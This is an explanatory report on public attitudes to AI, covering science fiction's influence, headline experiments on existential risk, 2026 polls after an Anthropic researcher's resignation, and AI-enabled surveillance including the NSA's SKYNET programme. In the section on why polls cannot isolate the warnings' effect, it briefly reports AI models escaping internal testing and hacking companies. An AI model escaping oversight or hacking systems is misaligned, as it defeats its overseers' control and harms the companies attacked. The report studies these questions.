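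Among people who took a side, 83 per cent of those who found AI on screen realistic were optimistic about its future, against 64 per cent of those who found it unrealistic. This is the opposite of what we would expect if films mainly taught viewers to dread AI. Perhaps the first group had friendly machines like Wall-E in mind more than hostile ones like Skynet. Optimism could also come first, since someone who expects great things of AI may find clever robots on screen more believable.

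All three surveys are limited because people choose what they watch, and a taste for science fiction may come with other traits, such as a love of gadgets, that shape opinions about AI. Brewer and colleagues reduced the problem by questioning the same people twice and allowing for their earlier opinions. That rules out the simplest explanation, that some groups of fans liked AI more to begin with, but something else about these people may still have changed their minds. "Science fiction" is also a broad category, and a survey that lumps *Star Trek* with *Terminator* could miss two strong effects that cancel each other out.

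All of these surveys date from 2020 or earlier, when few people had talked to a capable AI. Later work has not settled the matter. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of research published in English up to 2025, concludes that the effect depends heavily on context. For *Shaping Machines in Our Image*, Negi, Negi and colleagues surveyed 151 students at one Indian university, a sample too small and narrow to decide between the routes. In a convincing test, researchers would show different films to randomly chosen groups and ask them about AI weeks later, when the excitement had worn off.

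The trend in opinion is another reason to doubt that films are the main cause of people's fears. In 2020, 44 per cent of the people in Nader and colleagues' survey thought AI's positive impact on society outweighed the negative. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, only 34 per cent expected more good than harm, even though the poll offered no middle answer. The samples and wording differ, so the exact drop means little, but Americans seem to have become more negative about AI. *Terminator* was just as famous in 2020, so it can't easily explain the change.

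### Does fiction distort AI policy?

Some critics of AI regulation think that science fiction has frightened the public and lawmakers into bad decisions. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, says that "science fiction is no foundation for serious policymaking." Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) contrasts today's bleak films with *The Jetsons*, a cartoon about a future family with a flying car and a helpful robot.

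The legal version of this argument is that films have for decades shown computers and robots rebelling and killing people, which encourages audiences to see AI in a bad light. People who have absorbed these stories are too ready to support drastic measures, such as a pause in AI development, a legal moratorium, or a federal agency that licenses advanced AI. Because people tend to prefer whatever arrangement is already in place, a temporary ban could outlast the reason for it. Licences could slow innovation and make companies less competitive. On this view, lawmakers should correct for the influence of fiction before they decide.

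The claim that fiction shapes its audience's views has the weakest support. Neither the viewing habits that Brewer and colleagues measured nor the phrase "killer robots" had much effect on the general public. When Young and Carpenter asked people why they opposed autonomous weapons, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons.

Fiction can affect particular decisions. After the New York police acquired a robot dog in 2020, many residents thought of "Metalhead", an episode of *Black Mirror* in which similar machines hunt people. City Council members cited the resemblance when they attacked the plan, and the contract ended in April 2021, as Nader and colleagues recount. The episode gave opponents a vivid way to make their case, but people can object to police robots for reasons unrelated to television, so it is hard to tell whether the police would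 have kept the dog if the episode had never aired.

Even if a fear came from films, it could still be correct. The existence of a film in which AI turns on people is not evidence for or against that happening. Project Ploughshares' *The ‘Black Mirror’ spectre and autonomous weapons* agrees that *Terminator* is a poor guide to real weapons, but says that people often use the comparison to dismiss serious questions about human control. Vicsek and Pinter also warn that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film plot.

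Vicsek and Pinter's interviews with students suggest that fiction may even make people worry too little. Most of the students put the worst outcomes at least a century away, whereas Amodei thinks serious trouble from AI acting on its own may not be far off. People who associate a danger with science fiction may also assume it is distant. The finding worries Vicsek and Pinter for a different reason, which is that dramatic, remote dangers may distract people from problems AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Both concerns could be valid, because a person can find robot wars fascinating and still do nothing about either future dangers or present ones.

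People can take the danger of AI seriously and still reject how films portray it. In Nader and colleagues' focus groups, which watched clips from *Terminator 2*, only one participant thought a doomsday scenario realistic, and that participant said it would be nothing like the ones on screen. The participant imagined an AI that is brilliant in one way and stupid in another, and that destroys the world by accident while trying to improve some product. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes a similar machine, which turns the solar system into a calculator.

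The strongest argument that fiction distorts public views of AI is that it affects which dangers people look for. Someone who has learned about AI from *Terminator* will watch for a machine that hates people and may overlook one with a badly chosen goal. This is separate from the argument against a moratorium, which could be hard to lift whether or not the danger is real. Lawmakers have to weigh that drawback against the results of tests on AI systems, not against the source of voters' fears.

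### Orwell and the fear of surveillance

*Nineteen Eighty-Four* may shape fears of surveillance as *Terminator* shapes fears of an AI takeover, but the evidence is very thin. Jones and Paris's study of dystopian fiction and political attitudes is about the closest research on the question, and it is not about AI. Nader and colleagues asked about 15 films, series and games, but not Orwell's story.

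In a survey by Brewer and colleagues, 39 people mentioned Big Brother or surveillance when asked what came to mind about AI, and 35 mentioned Terminator or Skynet. The researchers counted Skynet as a reference to science fiction but grouped Big Brother with plain surveillance, under fears about AI. That seems reasonable, because "Big Brother" has become an ordinary phrase for a state that watches people, and many who use it have probably never read Orwell's novel. It also means the survey can't show how many of the 39 had Orwell in mind.

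The Budapest students imagined dictatorships, but the ones Vicsek and Pinter describe were run by machines. This is a little surprising in a country that was a one-party state until 1989, although the students were born after that and the interviewers had asked them about robots and AI. Perhaps people get a name for surveillance from Orwell, but his novel has almost no AI in it, so it doesn't help them imagine what AI adds.

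Fear of surveillance may also depend less on fiction. In Nader and colleagues' survey, 532 people said that AI can surveil people, and only 228 said that it can take over the world. These answers measure what people thought AI could do, not what they feared, but they suggest that surveillance already seemed real to many more people. Those who found AI on screen realistic were less likely than others to say that AI can carry out surveillance (45 per cent against 59). People who got information about AI from the news were more likely to say so, as were people who got it from entertainment, though by a smaller margin. If Drezner is right that people turn to fiction when they have too few historical examples, it makes sense that *Terminator* plays a bigger part in the fear of runaway AI than Orwell does in the fear of surveillance, since only surveillance has real cases to draw on.

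## How news coverage and expert warnings change opinion

News coverage and expert warnings are more likely than films to explain why Americans have become more negative about AI since 2020, because both have changed a great deal in that time. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics soon complained that the public was hearing too much about extinction and too little about everything else.

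### The distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects versions of it from the media. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this argument. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees the extinction story as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI companies. But Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, also said that current problems deserved our full attention, so technology companies have been on both sides of this argument.

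Some critics mean that people who hear about extinction will care less about, say, a biased hiring system. Others mean that lawmakers, companies and funders will neglect present harms, whatever the public thinks. Swoboda and colleagues mostly examine the claim about institutions, which they break down into four supposed effects of talk about extinction:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
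- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public debate towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that critics have shown this. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction, and some of the extra money could pay for work on present harms. Executives signed the 2023 statement, but so did academics, politicians and people from civil society. These objections are fair, but they show only that the critics haven't proved their case. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which is known for an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

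The claim about the public is much easier to test, because researchers can show people warnings and see what happens to their other worries.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. They preregistered the experiments, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines about AI, along with the articles' opening lines, in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone.

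Hoes and Gilardi then randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read none. Participants then rated statements about each kind of outcome. In the first study, they rated how capable AI was of causing the outcome. The researchers later suspected that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately about its likelihood over the next ten years and its impact if it happened. In the third study, they used all three ratings.

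The table shows how the headlines about existential risks changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remain statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses, and a dash means the study did not use that rating.

| What people rated | February 2024 (3,000 Americans) | May 2024 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June 2024 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
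| Capability of causing immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risks modestly more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. When the question was repeated in the third study on a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not significant after the correction. Most ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly, although they should have fallen if the distraction hypothesis were right. Only the rise in the first study was clearly more than chance.

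The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study. After the correction its p-value was 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold researchers usually use for significance, but the gap is too small to justify dismissing the result. The fall is also not tiny, at about 5 per cent of its scale, compared with 7 per cent for the largest effect on existential risks. The third study is a better reason for doubt, because it was larger and found no sign of a fall. But half of the people in the second study were British and nobody in the third was, so the headlines might have distracted Britons and not Americans.

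In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Reading five alarming headlines did not change this ranking. People rated the potential impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

Hoes and Gilardi give good reason to doubt that a few alarming headlines make people dismiss present harms. However, their main ratings are a weak test of distraction, because someone can rate both kinds of risk eight out of ten, while newspapers and voters have to prioritize. The experiments also can't show what months of coverage would do. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and answered in the first half of 2024, when warnings of extinction were much less prominent than in 2026.

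The experiments do not test the claim about institutions. A parliamentary committee that spends its year on superintelligence has less time for facial recognition, even if every voter cares about both. Researchers would have to follow budgets, hearings and laws to find out whether that happens. The immediate harms discussed in the paper are also mostly bias, misinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs, so its results are little help in judging whether fear of a takeover weakens fear of surveillance.

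### Which warnings move people

Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction doesn't move the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that AI could wipe out humanity and want strict regulation to prevent it, but argue that campaigns should focus on harms people can easily picture. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has lived through. They admit they have no direct evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

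An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

This kind of test ranks messages against one another but doesn't show how persuasive any of them is, because the researchers did not measure opinions before and after or check whether anyone signed a petition. With three messages per theme, one bad message can lower a whole theme's result, as happened to mental health, where a line about an AI therapist did very badly. The campaigners wrote the messages and favour concrete harms, so a rival group with better lines about extinction might get a different ranking.

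Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, even though they too are about mass death. Perhaps the difficulty of imagining how an AI would cause a catastrophe puts people off more than the catastrophe's size does. Messages about jobs and children may also have done best because people already care about those subjects. The result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, since a headline can convince someone that AI might be catastrophic without giving them any idea what to do about it. It also fits The Argument's finding that most voters who think extinction is likely don't rank AI among their top issues.

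A longer argument may do more than a slogan. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and objections for most of an hour. Audience members took the same survey before and after the event, estimating how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent among the 89 people who completed both surveys.

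The rise sounds more dramatic than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from one range (40 to 60 per cent) to the next. The average rose by only 6 points, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. The people who changed their minds were mostly new to the subject:

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
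| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

If this pattern held for the wider public, the first warning people heard would have the most effect, and each later one would have less. But the audience was far from typical. They had chosen to spend an evening at a talk about extinction, and 93 per cent agreed beforehand that preventing it should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent who agreed with the same statement in a 2023 national poll. The study also had no control group, and the speaker was one of its two authors. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have raised their estimates because they had just listened to him.

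The choice of words seems to matter less than the content. Many critics dislike describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", because they expect this to mislead people. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Participants read seven or eight pages about either chatbot technology or the systems that recommend films and products. Some read a version that used human terms, and others read a version that did not. The wording made little or no difference to views on almost every question, including whether humans might lose control of AI. This agrees with the earlier finding that calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" did not make Americans more opposed to them.

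Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The results on loss of control were inconclusive, even though the articles were about severe dangers. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which may have obscured any change. They did the same for safety testing, so that result could partly reflect the change in questions. The finding about society is firmer because that question stayed the same.

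All of these researchers measured opinions within minutes or hours, so none can say whether a reader is still worried a month later, or whether constant repetition makes people more afraid or just bored.

### The warnings of September 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. According to Fortune (2026), two current employees publicly backed some of what Coxon had written. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for slower development of advanced AI.

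A *Politico* poll of 2,064 American adults followed on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17 per cent who called it "almost certain". Forty-eight per cent wanted to pause AI development, while 31 per cent wanted to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. By the end of the month, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73 per cent were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival.

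The polls that YouGov and The Argument ran earlier in the year had produced much lower numbers, but their questions differed too much from *Politico*'s for the gap to show that fear had risen sharply. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could tell *Politico* that the risk is moderate and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely, without changing their mind.

The warnings may have been unusually believable because they came from insiders. In the *Politico* poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, while 26 per cent thought they were trying to make their products look powerful or important. The poll asked only about leaders, but an employee who resigns has less to gain from such marketing than a chief executive.

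The polls also show no obvious sign of distraction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC survey of a probability sample of 2,140 adults in late September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. One interviewee, a truck driver from Minnesota, said his main worry was losing his job, and he also brought up *Terminator*. As with the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, though, respondents did not have to choose between the two concerns.

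Worry seems to have been growing in Britain too. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, also from September, reports growing worry about AI's impact, but that includes lost jobs as well as extinction. Ipsos' *Britain's tech anxiety reaches record levels as public scepticism grows* (2026) covers technology in general. Neither is good evidence that the British became more afraid of a takeover, but together they suggest that American politics was not the only cause of the growing unease.

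### Why liberals and conservatives moved apart

In YouGov's American polls, concern that AI will end humanity has risen among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) asked people how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that year. By September 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives.

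Other polls also show a gap, though its size depends on the question:

| Poll | What people said | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% |
| *Politico*, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% |
| Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% |
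| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | Democrats about 75% | Republicans about 50% |

The gap is widest in the third row, which comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). This may be because "very serious" selects people with strong opinions, or because "risks" includes harms such as discrimination, on which the parties disagree more than they do on extinction.

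Party cues may explain much of this. A party cue is a statement or action by a politician that supporters use as a shortcut to form an opinion, especially on a subject they know little about. President Trump dismissed the warnings and opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage. That gave conservatives who trust him a reason to discount what Coxon wrote and liberals who dislike him a reason to take it more seriously, so the same article could have shifted their opinions in different directions.

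The timing partly supports this. For several years from 2021, Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI in daily life. But in a Pew survey in June 2025, a few months after Trump returned to office, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Since 2023, Republicans had become less worried and Democrats more worried.

Party cues on AI are still fairly weak. The Democrats have hardly any position for their supporters to adopt, and Ortutay and Sanders report that about four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI. Many Trump voters also disagree with the president, with 44 per cent telling *Politico* they wanted a pause. In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. Its measure combined 16 worries, so it could have missed a partisan gap on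 extinction alone, but the result suggests that AI was not yet a party issue in the way that immigration or abortion is.

YouGov also compared groups rather than tracking individuals. Some people who called themselves liberals in 2026 may have used another label in 2023 or been too young to take part. That could explain some of the 19-point rise, though probably not most of it.

### Why the polls can't isolate the effect of the warnings

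Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* credited Coxon's resignation with bringing AI risk to public attention. The resignation certainly reached many people, but much else had happened by then. *AISN #78* describes how AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked companies, and how people across the United States protested against data centres in July. Anyone who became more afraid of AI that summer may have been reacting to the hacks rather than to the people who warned about them. An election campaign was also under way, with data centres an issue in several major races.

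Unease was already growing before any of this. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a June survey, found that concern had been rising for years. Part of the reason may be that more people now use AI. In an earlier YouGov poll, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools fairly or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. If using AI makes people worry, concern would rise as the tools spread, even without expert warnings. Frequent users may also worry more because they read more about AI.

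Existing public worry may have made Coxon's warning famous, because people share a warning more readily when it expresses something they already fear. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote what Fortune calls a nearly identical post, which drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days, even though his argument was not obviously new. But views are a crude measure, and support from Coxon's colleagues probably helped his post spread.

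Everybody could see the warnings, so there is no control group. The closest substitute would be a survey already under way when the news broke, with some people interviewed a few days before and others a few days after. Interviewing the same people again months later would be better still, since it would show whether the effect lasted. The *Politico* and AP-NORC polls began only after the story had spread. YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives are three years apart, so they can't show in which month the rise occurred.

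The warnings probably had some effect, since the experiments show that even five headlines can make people take extinction more seriously. But the experiments don't show how large the effect was outside a survey, or how much of it remained after the president dismissed the warnings. If the escapes in July frightened people more than the resignation in September did, governments would calm the public more by preventing another escape than by arguing with the experts.

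## How surveillance systems turn AI into a fear of the state

People who fear surveillance can point to systems that governments already run, but many people know about these systems and don't mind them. In Britain, for example, most people support police use of facial recognition, which compares faces on camera with photographs of wanted people. People's fear of such a system depends a good deal on whom they expect it to target and how much they trust the officials who run it.

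### What AI adds to surveillance

Governments spied on their citizens long before AI, but they needed a lot of people to do it. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, an essay by an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, notes that one per cent of East Germans served as informants, in addition to the full-time staff of the Stasi, the secret police. At that rate, the United States would need about 3.4 million informants. The government would have to recruit them, read their reports and guard against leaks.

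AI could do much of this work, but it would also weaken a safeguard, because an agency that needs fewer people has fewer who could leak its secrets. Edward Snowden was able to leak files from the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spy agency, in 2013 because his job as a contractor gave him access to them.

The essay describes a hypothetical American tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order investigations of their political enemies. Each AI agent might follow the law and still take part in the abuse, because it sees only one taxpayer's file and can't tell that someone chose the target for political reasons. A human auditor who reads the news after work may notice a pattern. So even AI systems that individually behave well could serve a repressive government.

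The researcher also notes that AI can help to monitor officials. But the government being monitored usually decides whether to use it, so this safeguard needs a law or a court to enforce it.

American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) points out that each record may be harmless on its own, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and do so for millions of people at once.

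### Where errors and abuse enter

A surveillance system usually works in four stages, and each can go wrong by accident or by design:

| Stage | What happens | A possible error | A possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The state gathers phone records, images or purchased data | A record is out of date | Officials reuse data they gathered for another purpose |
| Matching | Software links a record or a face to a person | Two people look alike | Officials put a critic on the watchlist |
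| Scoring | Software estimates how suspicious the person is | An innocent person behaves like a suspect | Officials count attendance at protests as suspicious |
| Action | Officers stop, investigate or arrest the person | Officers trust the software too much | Officials pursue only their opponents |

Better software reduces errors, especially in matching and scoring, but it does not prevent abuse, and more accurate cameras would help a state find dissidents more reliably.

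Facial recognition software calculates how similar two faces are, and the police choose how similar they must be to trigger an alert. Requiring less similarity catches more wanted people but also leads police to stop more innocent ones. Policing Insight reports that the leading algorithms have false positive rates below 0.5 per cent in tests by NIST, the American standards agency, though the rates are slightly higher for non-white faces. But a system that wrongly matched 0.5 per cent of 100,000 passengers would flag 500 innocent people.

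The British Transport Police reduced the risk of accusing the wrong person by choosing a high match threshold for a trial at London stations that began in February 2026. Cameras compare passengers with a watchlist of people linked to serious offences, the system deletes the images of everyone else, and an officer reviews each alert before anyone approaches the passenger. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports that no alert had led to a confirmed match after six months.

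### The NSA's SKYNET

The NSA once used a programme called SKYNET to look for terrorists' couriers in Pakistani phone records. The best account is the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of internal slides from June 2012 that became public three years later as part of the Snowden files. The slides give enough figures to show how a small error rate can affect many people.

The NSA began with seven phones that it linked to couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. It searched for phones used in similar ways among about 55 million that it had seen in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. It used metadata, which records details including when a phone receives a call and which mast it connects to, but not what anyone says. From this, analysts calculated 80 features of each phone's use, such as how much it travelled and how many calls it received a day.

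They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort things into groups. To test it, they hid one courier's phone, trained the program on the other six and many random Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could pick out the hidden one. They repeated this for each of the seven. They assumed the random phones belonged to innocent people.

When the analysts set the threshold so that the program missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other phones. They then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent. Multiplying each rate by 55 million gives the number of false alarms, a calculation that Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* made for the first version.

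The slides don't say how many couriers there really were. The last column of the table supposes that there were 1,000, of whom the program would catch 500:

| Training examples | False-alarm rate | Innocent phones flagged | Flagged phones that belong to couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | About 1 in 200 |
| Known couriers plus phones from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | About 1 in 10 |

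Even if a program wrongly flags only 8 in every 100,000 innocent people's phones, most of the phones it flags would belong to innocent people, because their phones vastly outnumber couriers' phones. The share would be nine out of ten even in the better version, and nearly 99 out of 100 if the country had only 100 couriers. The same arithmetic applies to any search of a whole population for something rare.

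These figures are rough. The NSA counted "selectors", which identify phones or SIM cards, and one person can have several. The miss rate is based on seven phones, and the lower false-alarm rate amounts to about eight mistakes in a test on 100,000. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how the agency trained the program. The true error rates may have been higher.

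The NSA didn't have to act on every flagged phone, though, because it could rank them by score and look only at the top few hundred. The top 100 contained six phones the agency was already monitoring, whereas a random 100 would have contained 0.13 on average. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. The result shows that the program did much better than chance at finding the kind of person the NSA already suspected, but it can't show whether the NSA suspected the right people.

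One result shows how that can fail. Among phones that had been to Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. A reporter who covers militants has to travel to meet them, so his phone may well move like a courier's. Whoever prepared the slide listed him as a member of al-Qaeda despite noting, two lines later, that he worked for Al Jazeera, which could explain his travel.

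Privacy International's headline suggests that the programme may have killed thousands of innocent people, presumably because the United States was carrying out drone strikes in Pakistan. SC Magazine thought this unlikely. The slides describe a search for phones worth monitoring and don't mention strikes, so they are good evidence that the programme cast suspicion on innocent people, but not that it killed them.

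China's national network of police cameras is called Tianwang, or "Skynet", after an old saying that heaven's net has a wide mesh but lets nothing slip through. The Chinese name is meant to reassure people that criminals will not escape. In English, the name makes the network sound sinister, because Skynet is also the AI that turns on humanity in the Terminator films.

### Who accepts facial recognition and social credit

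*Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) compared attitudes to facial recognition in four countries, using a 2019 online survey. Acceptance was highest in China, at 67 per cent, followed by Britain (50), the United States (48) and Germany (38). Kostka had earlier surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users about social credit, a collection of government blacklists, local points schemes and commercial ratings that reward or punish people and companies for their conduct. About 80 per cent approved of social credit and 1 per cent disapproved. Wealthier, better-educated and urban people were especially likely to approve.

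Both surveys covered only people who use the internet, which leaves out many older and rural Chinese. A bigger problem is that some Chinese respondents may have given the safe answer. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) measured this tendency with list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Chinese respondents expressed about 25 percentage points less support for their government this way than when asked directly. If they exaggerated their acceptance of facial recognition by as much, the true figure would be about 42 per cent, below the British one. Questions about cameras are less sensitive than questions about the regime, so they probably exaggerated less, but China's lead is still much less certain than it looks.

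Some of the approval may be sincere but uninformed. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) told randomly chosen Chinese students that the state could use social credit for repression, and their support for the system fell significantly. Telling others that it helped maintain social order did not raise support. A government that controls the news can keep a surveillance system popular partly by controlling what people learn about it. Students do not represent the whole Chinese population, but random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than comparisons between countries.

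### Police cameras in Britain and the United States

British police increasingly use live facial recognition. Statewatch lists 14 forces in England and Wales that had used it by June 2026. The best survey of public opinion is the government's own. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* was based on a random sample of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, surveyed in January 2025. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the survey found that 64 per cent supported police use and 11 per cent opposed it, and independent researchers got similar results.

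In a University of Reading survey of 1,001 people in England and Wales in January 2026, almost 80 per cent were comfortable with the police using the technology to find people on watchlists, but only about 55 per cent trusted the police to use it responsibly. When the university asked the same questions across the UK in 2020, about as many people were comfortable with this use, but 63 per cent trusted the police. The slight difference in the areas surveyed probably doesn't explain the whole drop in trust.

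Londoners have similar reservations. In an Opinium poll that Jaffer describes, 70 per cent supported some police use of facial recognition, but two-thirds worried that errors could get innocent people arrested, and half saw a risk of racial bias. A company that sells "privacy-first" facial verification paid for the poll, so it had an interest in finding both support and worry.

American pollsters have recently asked more about AI surveillance in general than about police cameras. When Pew Research Center asked about the cameras in late 2021, 46 per cent of Americans thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, 27 per cent thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure.

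Surveillance of everyone is much less popular. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, reports a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 Americans on 25 February 2026. Fifty-four per cent called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous and a violation of privacy and civil liberties, while 30 per cent considered it necessary for safety. Even Republicans leaned against it, by 45 to 40 per cent. But 46 per cent of all respondents thought the government should be able to use AI surveillance on specific targets with a court warrant.

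The apparent contradiction between the British and American results comes partly from who is being targeted. A watchlist search is supposed to find wanted criminals, whereas mass surveillance by definition includes the person answering the question. The wording also matters, since few people will say they like something called "mass surveillance". Live facial recognition is hard to classify because the police have to scan every face to find the few on the list, and supporters tend to describe the list while opponents describe the scanning.

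### Anthropic and the Department of War

In February 2026, a public dispute broke out over how the American government may use AI. Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department's terms of use had always prohibited both uses. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

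Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to back down. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

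On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal letter that followed was narrower. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) said it affected customers only where they used Claude directly in contracts with the department.

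The parties disagreed mainly about what the law already prevents. According to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*, Pentagon officials said the restrictions were unnecessary because the military does not conduct domestic surveillance and humans remain involved in lethal decisions. Amodei replied that the law has not caught up with AI. If the government may lawfully buy data about Americans and have AI combine it, "all lawful uses" includes what many people would call mass surveillance. He objected to autonomous weapons on more practical grounds, because he thought today's AI was too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human, though such weapons might prove vital one day.

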